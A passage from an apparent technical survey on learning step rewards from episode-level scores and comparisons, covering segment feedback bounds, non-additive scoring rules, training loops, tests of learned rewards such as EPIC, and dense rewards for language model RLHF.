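The cause is again that labels on long stretches are nearly all the same. Suppose an episode has ten steps, worth 1 each under one policy and 0.9 each under another. If people label whole episodes, they give a thumbs down to about one episode in 22,000 under the first policy and one in 8,100 under the second. It takes about 111,000 episodes with each policy for the difference to equal two standard errors. If people label every step, they give a thumbs up 73% of the time under the first policy and 71% under the second, and 400 episodes with each are enough. Those 400 episodes need 4,000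 labels per policy, compared with 111,000 when people label whole episodes.

This depends on people judging against a fixed zero. If they instead gave a thumbs up to whatever was better than usual, the labels on whole episodes would be more evenly mixed, and dividing the episodes would help less.

Du and colleagues find almost no benefit from using more segments when people report the sum of the rewards in each one. Their upper bound of d√(HK) and lower bound of √(dHK) both hold for any number of segments m. They explain that the agent only needs to estimate the total return of each policy. More segments provide more observations, but each one contains less information about that total, and the two effects cancel.

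The gap between these two bounds means that segments could help when d is large. In the task used to prove Ren and Xie's lower bound, every step has its own state, so d is 2H. By the earlier calculation, seeing every reward in that task instead of only their sum reduces the number of episodes needed from H³/ε² to H²/ε². Segments are least useful when a few states recur many times, because the learner can then separate their rewards by comparing episode totals.

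Simulations by Du and colleagues with 100-step episodes agree with both of their results. With thumbs-up-or-down feedback, regret over 30,000 episodes fell rapidly as the number of segments rose. With sums as feedback, regret over 1,000 episodes barely changed when there were few segments and fell slightly when there were many. But the task with sums had only three states and five actions, so it could not have shown the larger benefit possible when every step has its own state.

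## When the final score is not a sum of step rewards

Most of the methods and bounds so far assume that the final score is the sum of the step rewards plus noise. If the steps combine in another way, regression can fit every recorded score and still learn the wrong rewards.

Suppose a judge scores each episode in the small example by its worst step. The steps still have values of 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, so "A then B" scores 1 and the other two episodes score 0. Regression fits these scores perfectly with A = 0.5, B = 0.5 and C = −0.5. It predicts a score of 1 for both "A then A" and "B then B", but "B then B" would score 2. Because A and B have equal learned rewards, an agent trained on them may get only half the best possible score.

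### Where adding up fails

A proof is valid only if every step is valid. If each valid step earns a reward of 1 and each invalid step earns 0, the final score is the product of the step rewards, so one invalid step makes the score 0. Some training methods for language models similarly credit a solution according to its weakest step, as a later section describes.

People's ratings can also depend heavily on a few moments. Psychologists have found that people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its end, a pattern called the peak–end rule. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a program that plans holidays and learns from customers' star ratings. One terrible day could lower the rating by far more than its share of the trip would suggest.

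In other tasks, the value of a step depends on what happened before it. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* describes a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the robot's state records only current requests and deliveries, no fixed reward for delivering coffee is correct. Researchers call such rewards non-Markovian because they depend on more than the current state and action.

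### When every step has to succeed

Ren and Xie, whose bounds for sums appeared in the previous section, also studied fixed datasets in which each label records only whether every step succeeded. They construct a family of tasks with no randomness in the transitions and good coverage of the best policy's steps (a coefficient of at most 2). For any learning method, at least one task in the family makes the learned policy fall short of the best one, on average, by

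$$J(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}[J(\hat\pi)] \;\ge\; \tfrac14\left(1 - n \cdot 2^{\,1-H}\right)$$

where n is the number of labelled episodes and J is now the probability of success. With 20 steps and 100,000 episodes, n · 2^(1−H) is about 0.19, so the shortfall is at least ¼ × 0.81, or about 0.20. Reducing the shortfall to 0.125 takes at least 262,144 episodes for 20 steps and about 268 million for 30 steps.

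A 20-step task shows why. Each step offers two actions, one of them correct, and an episode succeeds only if all 20 actions are correct. If the data-collecting policy picks between the actions with equal probability, about one episode in a million succeeds, so a dataset of 100,000 episodes has a 9% chance of containing a success. Without one, the learner can rule out at most 100,000 of about a million possible action sequences and has to guess among the rest. The learner's average shortfall in this task is about 0.9, so the bound of 0.20 is cautious.

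If the learner could see which steps succeeded, one episode would be enough, because a failed action means the other action is correct. If it saw only the number of successful steps, about 20 different episodes would be enough. A better model of the score would not help, since the learner in the theorem already knows that the score is a product.

More successes in the data would help. If the data-collecting policy chose correctly 90% of the time, 12% of the episodes would succeed, and a single success would show the right action at every step. For tasks of this kind, it makes sense to start from a policy or demonstrations that sometimes succeed.

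### Which scoring rules remain learnable

Other rules for combining step rewards are less harmful. Ren and Xie use two coefficients to describe how difficult a rule is, and prove that the number of episodes needed grows only in proportion to each coefficient and as a power of the horizon.

For any two candidate sets of step rewards, we can divide the squared difference between the rewards by the squared difference between the scores they produce. The reward process coefficient, κ, is the largest value of this ratio over all such pairs. When κ is large, very different step rewards can produce almost the same scores, so the labels barely distinguish them.

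For the 20-step task with coin tosses, κ is about 10 million. If a wrong action multiplied the score by 0.9 instead of 0, κ would be about 7, and if the score were the number of successful steps, κ would be 1. Learning is therefore so hard mainly because one failure hides everything else that happened in the episode, not because the score is a product.

During planning, the algorithm estimates the value of a step by combining its reward with the value of the next state. The Bellman inverse coefficient, χ, measures how much this shrinks a difference in step rewards. With a sum, the difference stays the same and χ is 1. With a product, the reward is multiplied by the value of the next state. If success from there is very unlikely, the estimate is close to zero whether or not the current step succeeds, and χ is large.

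The guarantee also requires the learner to know the rule, and the rule must allow planning with averages. Rules that score an episode by its worst moment generally do not allow this. Suppose the current step is worth 5 and the worst later moment is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10. The score is then equally likely to be 0 or 5, so it averages 2.5. But replacing the value of the worst later moment with its average, 5, would give a score of 5.

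Learning may still be possible when κ is large. κ can be infinite even when the score is an ordinary sum of step rewards, because potential-based shaping changes the step rewards without changing any score. Ren and Xie's separate theorem for sums covers that case.

When the rule for combining step rewards into the final score is known, a simple transformation sometimes turns the score into a sum. For example, if the score is a product of positive step rewards, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. This works for exact scores, but not when a step reward can be zero or when the label is only a random success or failure.

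### Giving the reward a memory

If nobody knows the rule, the learner has to discover it from the scores. Early and colleagues do this by treating the task as multiple-instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which each label applies to a whole group of items, called a bag. Here the episode is the bag, its steps are the items and its score is the label.

Their model still adds up step rewards, but each reward can depend on a hidden memory m of earlier steps:

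$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h, m_h), \qquad m_h = \delta(m_{h-1}, s_h, a_h)$$

The function δ updates the memory after each step. With a suitable memory, even a score set by the worst step can be written as a sum of step rewards. The memory stores the lowest value so far, and each reward is the change in that value. In "B then C", the rewards are 2 for B and −2 for C, which add up to the correct score of 0.

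The method works as follows:

1. An LSTM serves as δ and keeps the memory.
2. A small network uses the memory and the current step to produce a reward.
3. The program adds up the rewards and adjusts both networks to reduce the squared difference from the recorded score.
4. When the agent trains on the learned rewards, it receives the memory as part of its state.

An agent cannot plan for a reward that depends on information it cannot see. Agents trained on the true reward but without this information performed poorly.

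Early and colleagues tested the method on five tasks. In the first four, the agent moves around a square for 100 steps and its state contains only its position.

| Task | What the reward depends on |
|---|---|
| Timer | A treasure zone costs 1 point per step for the first 50 steps, then earns 1 point per step |
| Moving | The treasure zone moves from side to side |
| Key | The treasure zone earns points only after the agent has collected a key |
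| Charger | The treasure zone earns more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone |
| Lunar Lander | A craft has to spend 50 steps on a landing pad, then take off and hover |

They compared four models. One adds up independent step rewards, as ordinary regression does. Another uses an LSTM to predict the score and credits steps as RUDDER does. The last two produce step rewards directly from the LSTM's memory, and one of these also gives the reward network the current step. The table shows each model's mean squared error on test data for Key and for a simpler problem called Dial, in which each step turns a hidden dial and earns the dial's position multiplied by a visible number.

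| Model | Key, score | Key, step reward | Dial, score | Dial, step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent step rewards | 7.76 | 0.011 | 5.49 | 0.954 |
| LSTM predicting the score | 0.36 | 0.010 | 0.43 | 0.244 |
| LSTM producing step rewards | 0.49 | 0.002 | 0.11 | 0.026 |
| LSTM producing step rewards, with the current step | 0.39 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.022 |

On Key, the LSTM that predicts the score had the lowest score error, but its step rewards were hardly better than those of the model without memory. Training it on the score alone did not make the changes in its prediction accurate.

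The last model in the table also produced the best agents. In Lunar Lander, only agents trained with its rewards reliably learned to hover after taking off. On that task and on Timer, they outperformed agents that had the true rewards and the true hidden information. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned memory was easier for the agents to use.

To test the effect of noise, they swapped scores between episodes in the four simpler tasks. On every measure except the step-reward error in Timer, they had to swap at least 30% of the scores before the best model did as badly as the model without memory did with none swapped. But all the scores came from a program, and random swaps are unlike the systematic errors that people make.

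If the labels came from humans and the memory captured the peak–end rule, an agent could earn high ratings with one spectacular moment and a good ending. Early and colleagues leave open whether the agent should exploit such a bias or ignore it, but argue that the model has to include it either way.

### Weighting the steps

Some scores cover only part of an episode. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, call each scored segment a bag and its score a bagged reward. Their Reward Bag Transformer assigns each step a reward that can depend on both earlier and later steps in the segment. It learns to make these rewards add up to the segment's score and also to predict the next state.

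The method did well on simulated robots. With segments of 25 to 200 steps, it reached a return of 5,360 on Ant, compared with 2,662 for randomized return decomposition and 269 for equal sharing. At these lengths, all three methods scored between 10,000 and 11,100 on HalfCheetah. With segments of 100 to 500 steps, the method still reached 10,881 on HalfCheetah, while the other two fell to 8,591 and 5,944.

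The scores in these tests were sums of step rewards, so the improvement cannot have come from handling scores that are not sums. Removing either the attention to later steps or the prediction of the next state made the results worse. Training took 22 hours, about the same as randomized return decomposition, while equal sharing took one hour.

The same group dropped the requirement that the rewards add up. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, use the term composite delayed reward for a score that may combine the steps of a segment in any way. Their model, CoDeTr, predicts the score as a weighted sum:

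$$\hat R(\tau) = \sum_{h} w_h\, \hat r_h$$

A Transformer calculates each reward r̂ from the steps up to that point. An attention layer then compares all the steps in the segment and gives each a weight w. The weights average 1, and a weight of 1 for every step gives an ordinary sum. The program fits the rewards and weights together by minimising the squared error on the score. It then uses the model to label stored steps for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

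The CoDeTr paper tests its method with four scoring rules. Among these, "sum of squares" squares each step reward before adding, and "square of sum" adds first and then squares. Both keep the original sign. "Soft maximum" is a weighted sum that gives most of the weight to the best steps. The table shows results for Ant with segments of 25 to 200 steps, averaged over three runs.

| Scoring rule | Equal sharing | Randomized return decomposition | Reward Bag Transformer | CoDeTr |
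|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Sum of squares | −0.06 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Square of sum | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Soft maximum | −0.01 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The results are fractions of the highest possible score, and only comparisons within a row are meaningful. For example, an agent that earned half the maximum reward at every step would get 0.25 for the sum of squares but 0.5 for the soft maximum.

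CoDeTr had the highest average for all three of the new rules, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The sum of squares is still a sum, because each squared reward depends only on the current state and action. Methods that assume a sum can represent it exactly, so their poor results must have another cause. The square of the sum becomes an ordinary sum if the engineer takes the square root and keeps the sign. Only the soft maximum cannot be turned into a sum so easily. Under that rule, CoDeTr led the Reward Bag Transformer by 0.06, while results varied between runs by about 0.1.

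The learned weights are more convincing evidence that CoDeTr can discover the rule. In an example with 25-step segments, the weights stayed close to 1 when the score was a sum, and peaked at the steps with the highest true rewards when it was a soft maximum. Performance declined as the segments grew longer, so assigning credit over long periods remains difficult for the model.

*Preference Transformer* (2023) applies the same idea to comparisons. It replaces the plain sum in the preference model with a weighted sum of rewards that depend on earlier steps.

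*Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) trains a Transformer to predict the return and derives step rewards from the model's attention calculation. These rewards do not have to add up to the score, even approximately, so the usual proof that they preserve the best policy does not apply.

### How to notice the problem

A practitioner can check for this problem by holding out some labelled episodes and fitting both a model that sums independent step rewards and a sequence model, such as an LSTM, to the rest. If the held-out error is high for the sum model but low for the sequence model, the score probably depends on the order of the steps or how they interact. On Key, the errors were 7.76 for the sum model and 0.36 to 0.49 for the sequence models. If both errors are high, the labels may be too noisy or too few. The same check works for comparisons, using the average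 loss on held-out pairs.

A sum model can have low error on the training episodes even when the final score is not a sum of step rewards. In the worst-step example at the start of this section, the sum model fits all three scores perfectly, and its mistake appears only on a new episode such as "B then B". The held-out data should therefore include episodes from newer policies, which may combine familiar steps in new ways.

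The errors also need a baseline, such as the error from always predicting the average score. In the 20-step task where every step has to succeed, a model that always predicts failure has a mean squared error of about one in a million, yet it gives the agent nothing to learn from. With pass-or-fail labels, it helps to count the successes before fitting a model.

If the sum model fails the check, the simplest fix may be to add the missing information to the state. The score becomes a sum of step rewards again if the state records whether the agent holds the key in the Key task, or the time in the Timer task. A learned memory is more useful when nobody knows what information is missing, but it needs enough training data. Early and colleagues used several thousand labelled episodes for each task.

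## Training a policy on the learned reward and testing it

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train a policy on the learned step rewards. But as the policy improves, it reaches states and takes actions that were rare in the data used to learn the rewards. Most practical methods therefore alternate between fitting the rewards and training the policy.

### The training loop

The loop has five steps:

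1. Run the current policy, and store its states, actions and scores. If the labels are comparisons, ask people to compare some of the new episodes or clips.
2. Update the reward network on the labels collected so far.
3. Use the updated network to recalculate the rewards of the stored steps.
4. Train the policy on these rewards.
5. Return to step 1.

Without the third step, the agent would train on a mixture of old and new rewards. The program can store the agent's steps without rewards and run the reward network on each one when the policy trains on it.

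Relabelling matters most for off-policy algorithms, which reuse steps from earlier versions of the policy. Ren and colleagues updated the policy on 256 stored steps after every new step. On-policy algorithms, such as PPO, need more episodes because they learn only from those of the current policy. Ren and colleagues give this as one reason why RUDDER and two other methods learned more slowly than theirs. With off-policy learning, however, the Q-values still reflect the old rewards for a while after each refit.

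How long the policy trains between refits also matters. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, varied this on HalfCheetah while keeping the number of simulated comparisons fixed. More training gave the policy a higher true return. But when they froze the learned reward and trained a new policy on it from scratch, the new policy did worse. They suggest that a highly trained policy produces mostly good clips, so the reward network learns little about how a poor policy, such as a new one, can improve. They found no significant effect in small grid worlds, but it is still sensible to collect labels from early in training and keep them.

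Refitting the reward often can make training unstable, because a small change in the reward can completely change the best policy. In tests by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the policies from several methods got worse or oscillated as more comparisons came in. Saving earlier policies and choosing the one with the highest true score limits the damage.

The size of the rewards also affects training, even though multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change the best policy. For instance, soft actor-critic adds a bonus for acting randomly, so very small rewards lead to nearly random behaviour unless the program adjusts that bonus. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation avoids this. Subtracting their average is riskier because it changes the shared constant.

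Discounting has a similar side effect. Ren and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.99, which multiplies a reward 1,000 steps away by 0.00004. Step rewards largely solve this problem because they arrive sooner. But moving a reward from step 100 to step 1 makes it worth 2.7 times as much at the start of the episode, so two sets of rewards with the same totals can lead to different policies.

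### Whether to keep the true score

An example shows why keeping the true score in training can help, and how step rewards can be wrong even when they fit the scores perfectly. Suppose a delivery robot works in episodes of 15 steps. Picking up a parcel earns 0, driving earns −1 and handing over the parcel earns 5. A delivery takes these three steps and adds 4 to the score. Every recorded episode contains between one and five complete deliveries, and the robot waits during any remaining steps, which earns 0.

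A regression could learn a reward of 4 for picking up a parcel and 0 for everything else. These rewards predict every recorded score exactly, and would do the same for held-out episodes of this kind. But the robot can also put a parcel down and pick it up again. If it does this for a whole episode, it makes eight pick-ups and gets a true score of 0, but its predicted return is 32, compared with 20 for five deliveries.

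| Reward used in training | Total for five deliveries | Total for eight pick-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward alone | 20 | 32 |
| Learned reward plus the true score | 40 | 32 |
| Learned reward plus a correction at the end | 20 | 0 |

LIRPG, one of the methods that Ren and colleagues tested, trains the policy on the sum in the second row. That sum is enough to make the robot deliver parcels here, but a larger error in the learned reward could outweigh the true score. The correction in the third row, which RUDDER uses, always restores the true total. Rescaling the learned reward without also rescaling the score changes their relative weights.

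Both remedies require a true score for every episode on which the policy trains. A simulator can supply these scores easily, but collecting them from human raters is expensive, and comparisons do not provide them. Using the score or correction also brings back part of the original delay in reward.

### Why fitting the reward first can fail

The loop usually fits one set of rewards and then treats it as correct while the policy explores. Chen and colleagues prove that this can trap the agent forever, even in a task with two steps and no randomness. There are two candidate sets of rewards, and the agent does not know which is true:

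| | True rewards | Rival rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First step, either action | 0.20 | 0 |
| Second step, action 1 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Second step, action 2 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| **Total with action 1** | **0.40** | **0.38** |
| **Total with action 2** | **0.39** | **0.39** |

As long as the agent has only taken action 2 in the second step, both candidates fit its scores perfectly. If the regression selects the rival rewards, action 2 looks better than action 1, so the agent takes it again and gets another score of 0.39, which also fits both candidates. The agent therefore never tries action 1, the only action that could reveal the mistake.

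The agent in the proof explores by considering several value functions that roughly fit the learned rewards and following the one that predicts the highest return. This exploration doesn't help because the agent is optimistic only about the values and takes the learned rewards as given.

The loss here is only 0.01 per episode, but it can be much larger with other rewards. Suppose the first step is really worth 0.5 and the second-step actions 0.49 and 0, while the rival rewards are 0, 0.4 and 0.5. The same algorithm can then keep earning 0.5 per episode when 0.99 is available. The proof assumes that the regression always chooses the rival rewards when both sets fit the data equally well. An occasional random action would also let the agent find the better action in this small task, but in a long task, random actions may almost never produce the episode that shows which rewards are correct.

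This is why the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, introduced earlier, fits the rewards and the values together. It maximises

$$\lambda\, f(s_1) - L_{\text{value}}(f, \hat r) - L(\hat r)$$

Here f(s₁) is the predicted return from the start, L is the squared error on the scores, and L_value measures how inconsistent the values f are with the rewards r̂. λ sets the strength of the optimism. After enough episodes with action 2, only two combinations still fit well: the true rewards with a predicted return of 0.40, and the rival rewards with 0.39. The algorithm selects the first and tries action 1, and the resulting score of 0.40 rules out the rival rewards.

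When rewards are learned from comparisons, the algorithm could inflate any prediction by adding a constant to all the rewards. Chen and colleagues prevent this by maximising the predicted advantage over a fixed reference policy.

With a fixed dataset, the agent can't try action 1, so pessimism is safer than optimism. The cautious algorithm of Jia and colleagues rates each action by its least favourable fit to the data. If the data contain only action 2, the algorithm rates action 1, which could be worth 0.40, at 0.38. It keeps action 2 because that action is certain to be worth 0.39.

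Searching over all combinations of rewards and values is impractical with large neural networks. A common rough substitute is to train a group of reward networks, called an ensemble, on different samples of the data. The reward is uncertain where their predictions differ.

### How learned rewards go wrong

| Problem | Sign |
|---|---|
| The reward is accurate only for old episodes | Low error on held-out old episodes, high error on the new policy's episodes |
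| The reward pays for something that accompanies success without causing it | High accuracy on held-out labels, but the reward rises when only the accompanying event changes |
| The policy exploits errors in the reward | The predicted return keeps rising while the true score stalls or falls |
| The reward is adequate, but policy training failed | A known good policy has a higher predicted return than the trained one |

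The second problem is causal confusion. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied it on simulated robots, with a program judging 52,326 comparisons per task. The table compares policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true reward, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Predicted return (learned / true reward) | True return (learned / true reward) | Success rate (learned / true reward) |
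|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 45 / 3 | −43 / −6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 277 / 124 | −27 / 129 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 17 / 10 | −47 / 248 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward ranked the worse policy higher, so the fault lay in the reward rather than the policy training. In HalfCheetah with the same number of comparisons, the policy trained on the learned reward did badly, but the learned reward correctly ranked it below the policy trained on the true reward, so the fault lay in the policy training.

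The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Fast movement correlated slightly with high reward in the training data, and spinning was far faster than any movement in those data. The feeding robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. In nearly all its training episodes, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the network had learned to reward a lower signed distance to the mouth instead of a distance close to zero. The signed distance becomes negative on the far side of the mouth.

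Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching robot. It did not help the feeding robot, for which the misleading input was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the reward needs. Missing inputs also caused failures. When the reward network was not given the food's position, the feeding robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%, because it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without this input, so only the reward network needed it.

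Exact labels for every step do not necessarily prevent causal confusion. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained networks on the true reward of each step in an expert's episodes. One network still relied on the wrong visual cue. In a modified environment, an agent following that network's reward would have gone to an object that destroys the goal and received a true return of zero.

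Tien and colleagues tried two remedies without success. First, they penalised the policy for leaving the training data, using a classifier that distinguished old steps from new ones. The policy exploited the classifier's errors as well, and its performance got worse. They also tried the training loop for 50 rounds, with ten new episodes in each. Accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed high, but the policy still performed poorly. Refitting the reward therefore does not guarantee a good policy, although collecting comparisons throughout training was important in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*.

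Ensembles worked better in a small test by McKinney and colleagues. An agent earned reward for staying in one of two connected rooms, so the data contained little about the other room. Single reward networks sometimes gave states in that other room a very high reward by accident. New policies trained on those rewards varied widely, and some earned almost nothing. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the policy trained alongside the reward. The accidental errors differed between networks and partly cancelled. An error that comes from the data, such as the one about the spoon, would probably affect all five networks and so remain in the average.

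Training for too long on a fixed reward can also cause the third problem in the table. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept training policies on their repaired rewards longer than they had during the repair. The traffic and pandemic policies stayed as good or improved, but the insulin-dosing policy eventually got worse. A developer who watched only the predicted return could miss this decline, so it helps to score a few episodes at regular intervals and stop when the true score no longer improves.

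### Testing a learned reward

The tests below are ordered roughly from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most. A reward that fails an early test usually needs more work before the later ones are worth running.

The error on held-out scores or comparisons is useful for checking whether the score is a sum of step rewards, but it doesn't reliably show which of two accurate rewards will train a better policy. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the comparisons, some rewards with 99.5% accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

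The held-out set should also include both good and bad episodes, because the correlation between predicted and true returns depends on how much the returns vary. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) tested rewards in a maze where a simulated ball has to get around a wall. For a reward learned from comparisons, the correlation was 0.999 on episodes of random actions and about 0.74 on an expert's episodes, yet policies trained on this reward were nearly as good as the expert. An expert's episodes have similar returns, so even small errors reduce the correlation.

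**Fresh episodes.** The next test is to run the newly trained policy, score its episodes and compare the scores with the predicted returns. For the delivery robot, the held-out error was zero, but the first fresh episode would have a predicted return of 32 and a score of 0. This test needs only a few new labels and no simulator. When the reward is learned from comparisons, people can compare new episodes with old ones. If they prefer the old ones but the learned reward gives the new ones higher returns, the policy is exploiting an error in the learned reward.

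**Correlation with known step rewards.** In a simulator, researchers can hide the true step rewards during training, then use them to test the learned rewards. Ren and colleagues plotted the learned rewards of 1,000 steps against the distance the robot moved forward in each step and found a high correlation. For the delivery robot, the correlation between the learned and true rewards across picking up, driving and handing over is −0.36.

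A reward with a low correlation is not always bad. If the robot had to complete every delivery it started, rewarding it for the pick-up would be harmless shaping, but the correlation would still be −0.36.

**Distance between reward functions.** Gleave and colleagues designed a measure called EPIC that ignores such harmless differences. It applies to rewards that can also depend on the next state s′. First, it removes any shaping by calculating

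$$C(r)(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r(s',A,S') - r(s,A,S') - \gamma\, r(S,A,S')\big]$$

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. If shaping raises the reward for entering a state, it lowers the rewards for leaving that state, and the averages in the formula cancel the two effects. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of steps:

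$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. The table shows each reward's distance from the true reward in the maze and the true return of policies trained from scratch on it. The researchers built the "Mirage" reward to fool the test. It equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

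| Reward | Distance, random actions | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture of both | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Fitted by regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

The reward learned by regression was closer to the true reward than the one learned from comparisons, but the resulting policies were almost equally good. Mirage looked nearly perfect when tested on steps from the random or expert policy, because neither policy often reached the spot where it was wrong. The error showed up on steps from a mixture of the two policies, which got around the wall and then strayed from the goal.

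Tien and colleagues found that the choice of steps could also change which of two learned rewards looked better. A larger network's reward was closer to the true reward than a smaller network's on the data used to fit them (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the steps that the trained policy visited (0.707 against 0.598).

Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from training on the wrong reward shrinks to zero as the distance between the two rewards does, provided the chosen steps cover the best policies for both. But their bound on the loss is very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ideal coverage, a distance of 0.036 still allows a loss of 57 times the typical size of a step reward.

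*STARC* (2023) proves that a small distance on any measure of this type does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. Suppose one reward gives 1 for going left and −1 for going right, and another does the reverse. Both also give 100 or −100 depending on a coin toss that decides the next state. This shared term makes the two rewards almost perfectly correlated, so the distance between them is only 0.01, even though their best actions are opposite.

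EPIC has two other weaknesses. First, its formula combines states and next states at random, including pairs that can never occur in the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that learned rewards are unreliable for such pairs, and proposes a distance that accounts for the environment's transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with samples that contain few of the possible transitions. Second, EPIC ignores the shared constant, so it can miss an error that makes the agent stop too early or too late.

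All these distances need a true reward for comparison. When there isn't one, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data, since a reward that several methods produce is more likely to be right. But methods trained on the same data may all learn the same false cue.

The test that takes the most computation is to freeze the reward, train a new policy on it from scratch and measure the policy's true score. A policy trained alongside the reward can do well even if the final reward is poor, because it learned from a series of earlier rewards and needs the current one to be right only near its usual behaviour. In the maze, Gleave and colleagues also tested a method that learns a reward from demonstrations. The policy trained alongside the reward had a return of −5.4, but new policies trained on the finished reward averaged −27.3. New policies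 trained on the rewards that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repaired were reliably good from different random starts.

Even retraining can miss errors that don't matter in the original environment. Suppose A is the best outcome, B the second best and C the worst, but the learned reward swaps B and C. The agent still chooses A, and the mistake appears only when A is unavailable. Testing in a modified environment can reveal such errors. When Gleave and colleagues moved the wall in the maze and trained new policies there, the reward learned by regression led to a return of −6.3 and the one learned from comparisons to −5.0, compared with −6.6 for the true reward.

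## Spreading one score over a language model's answer

Language model training often combines the two approaches. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model then scores only the finished answer, so the policy again gets one reward after hundreds of tokens. Training usually assigns the whole score to the last token and zero to the rest. A small penalty at each token keeps the policy close to the model it started from, but it doesn't show which tokens contributed to the score. Redistribution can divide the score among the tokens, the reasoning steps or the turns of a conversation.

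### Scoring unfinished answers

The simplest method applies RUDDER's idea without training a new network. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, run the reward model on every beginning of the answer and give each token the change in score that it causes:

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

Here x is the prompt and y with index ≤ t is the first t tokens of the answer. The token rewards add up to the answer's score minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every answer to it, so subtracting it doesn't change their ranking. The method takes almost no extra compute, because the reward model already processes every position when it scores the full answer.

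Suppose the prompt asks whether 91 is prime, and the model answers, "No. It is 7 times 13. Nor is 97." The last sentence is false, since 97 is prime. Suppose also that the reward model scores the prompt alone at 0.2.

| Part of the answer | Score so far | Reward at the end only | Change in score | Attention weight | Share by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No." | 0.6 | 0 | +0.4 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
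| "It is 7 times 13." | 1.5 | 0 | +0.9 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| "Nor is 97." | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| **Total** | | **0.8** | **0.6** | **1** | **0.80** |

A training algorithm that credits each part with all the reward from that point on would give the three parts 0.6, 0.2 and −0.7. Each number is the final score minus the score just before that part. RED therefore uses the reward model's score for the unfinished answer as a baseline. This leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates less noisy, provided the score for the unfinished answer predicts the final score well. It may not, because the reward model learns only from comparisons of finished answers. RUDDER, by contrast, also trains its network to predict the return from earlier steps.

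The last two columns of the table show an alternative from Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Like Hindsight PRIOR, the method treats attention weights as a measure of importance. It takes them from the last layer of the reward model and divides the score in proportion:

$$\hat r_t = \beta\,\alpha_t R(x,y) + (1-\beta)\,R(x,y)\cdot[\,t \text{ is the last token}\,]$$

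where α_t is the weight of token t and β sets how much of the score to spread. The weights add up to 1, so every answer keeps its total and the best policy stays the best. But attention measures influence, whether good or bad. In the example, the false sentence gets the largest share because it affected the score most, even though it lowered it.

A second weakness of this method is that an early token's share of the score depends on what the model writes later, whereas most training algorithms assume that a reward is fixed once received. The false sentence also reduced the shares of the two parts before it, but an algorithm that counts only later rewards ignores that loss when it assigns credit to the sentence.

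Chan and colleagues report that their method made training faster and more stable in three settings. When Li and colleagues tested that method on question answering, it did worse than PPO with the whole score at the end. Their own method, RED, did better, but how much better depends on the judge. The table compares PPO with and without RED. The last column shows how often GPT-4 judged the trained model's answer better than the answer from the model before reinforcement learning, minus how often it judged it worse.

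| Task | Base model | Reward model's score (PPO / with RED) | GPT-4 wins minus losses, in points (PPO / with RED) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | LLaMA-7B | 1.46 / 3.48 | +2 / +39 |
| Question answering | LLaMA3-8B | 3.97 / 5.63 | +12.5 / +13 |
| Question answering | Qwen2.5-7B | 4.16 / 4.50 | +6.5 / +5 |
| Summarisation | LLaMA-7B | 0.218 / 0.222 | +15 / +33 |
| Summarisation | LLaMA3-8B | 1.88 / 1.99 | +59.5 / +57 |
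| Summarisation | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 / 1.67 | +31 / +44 |

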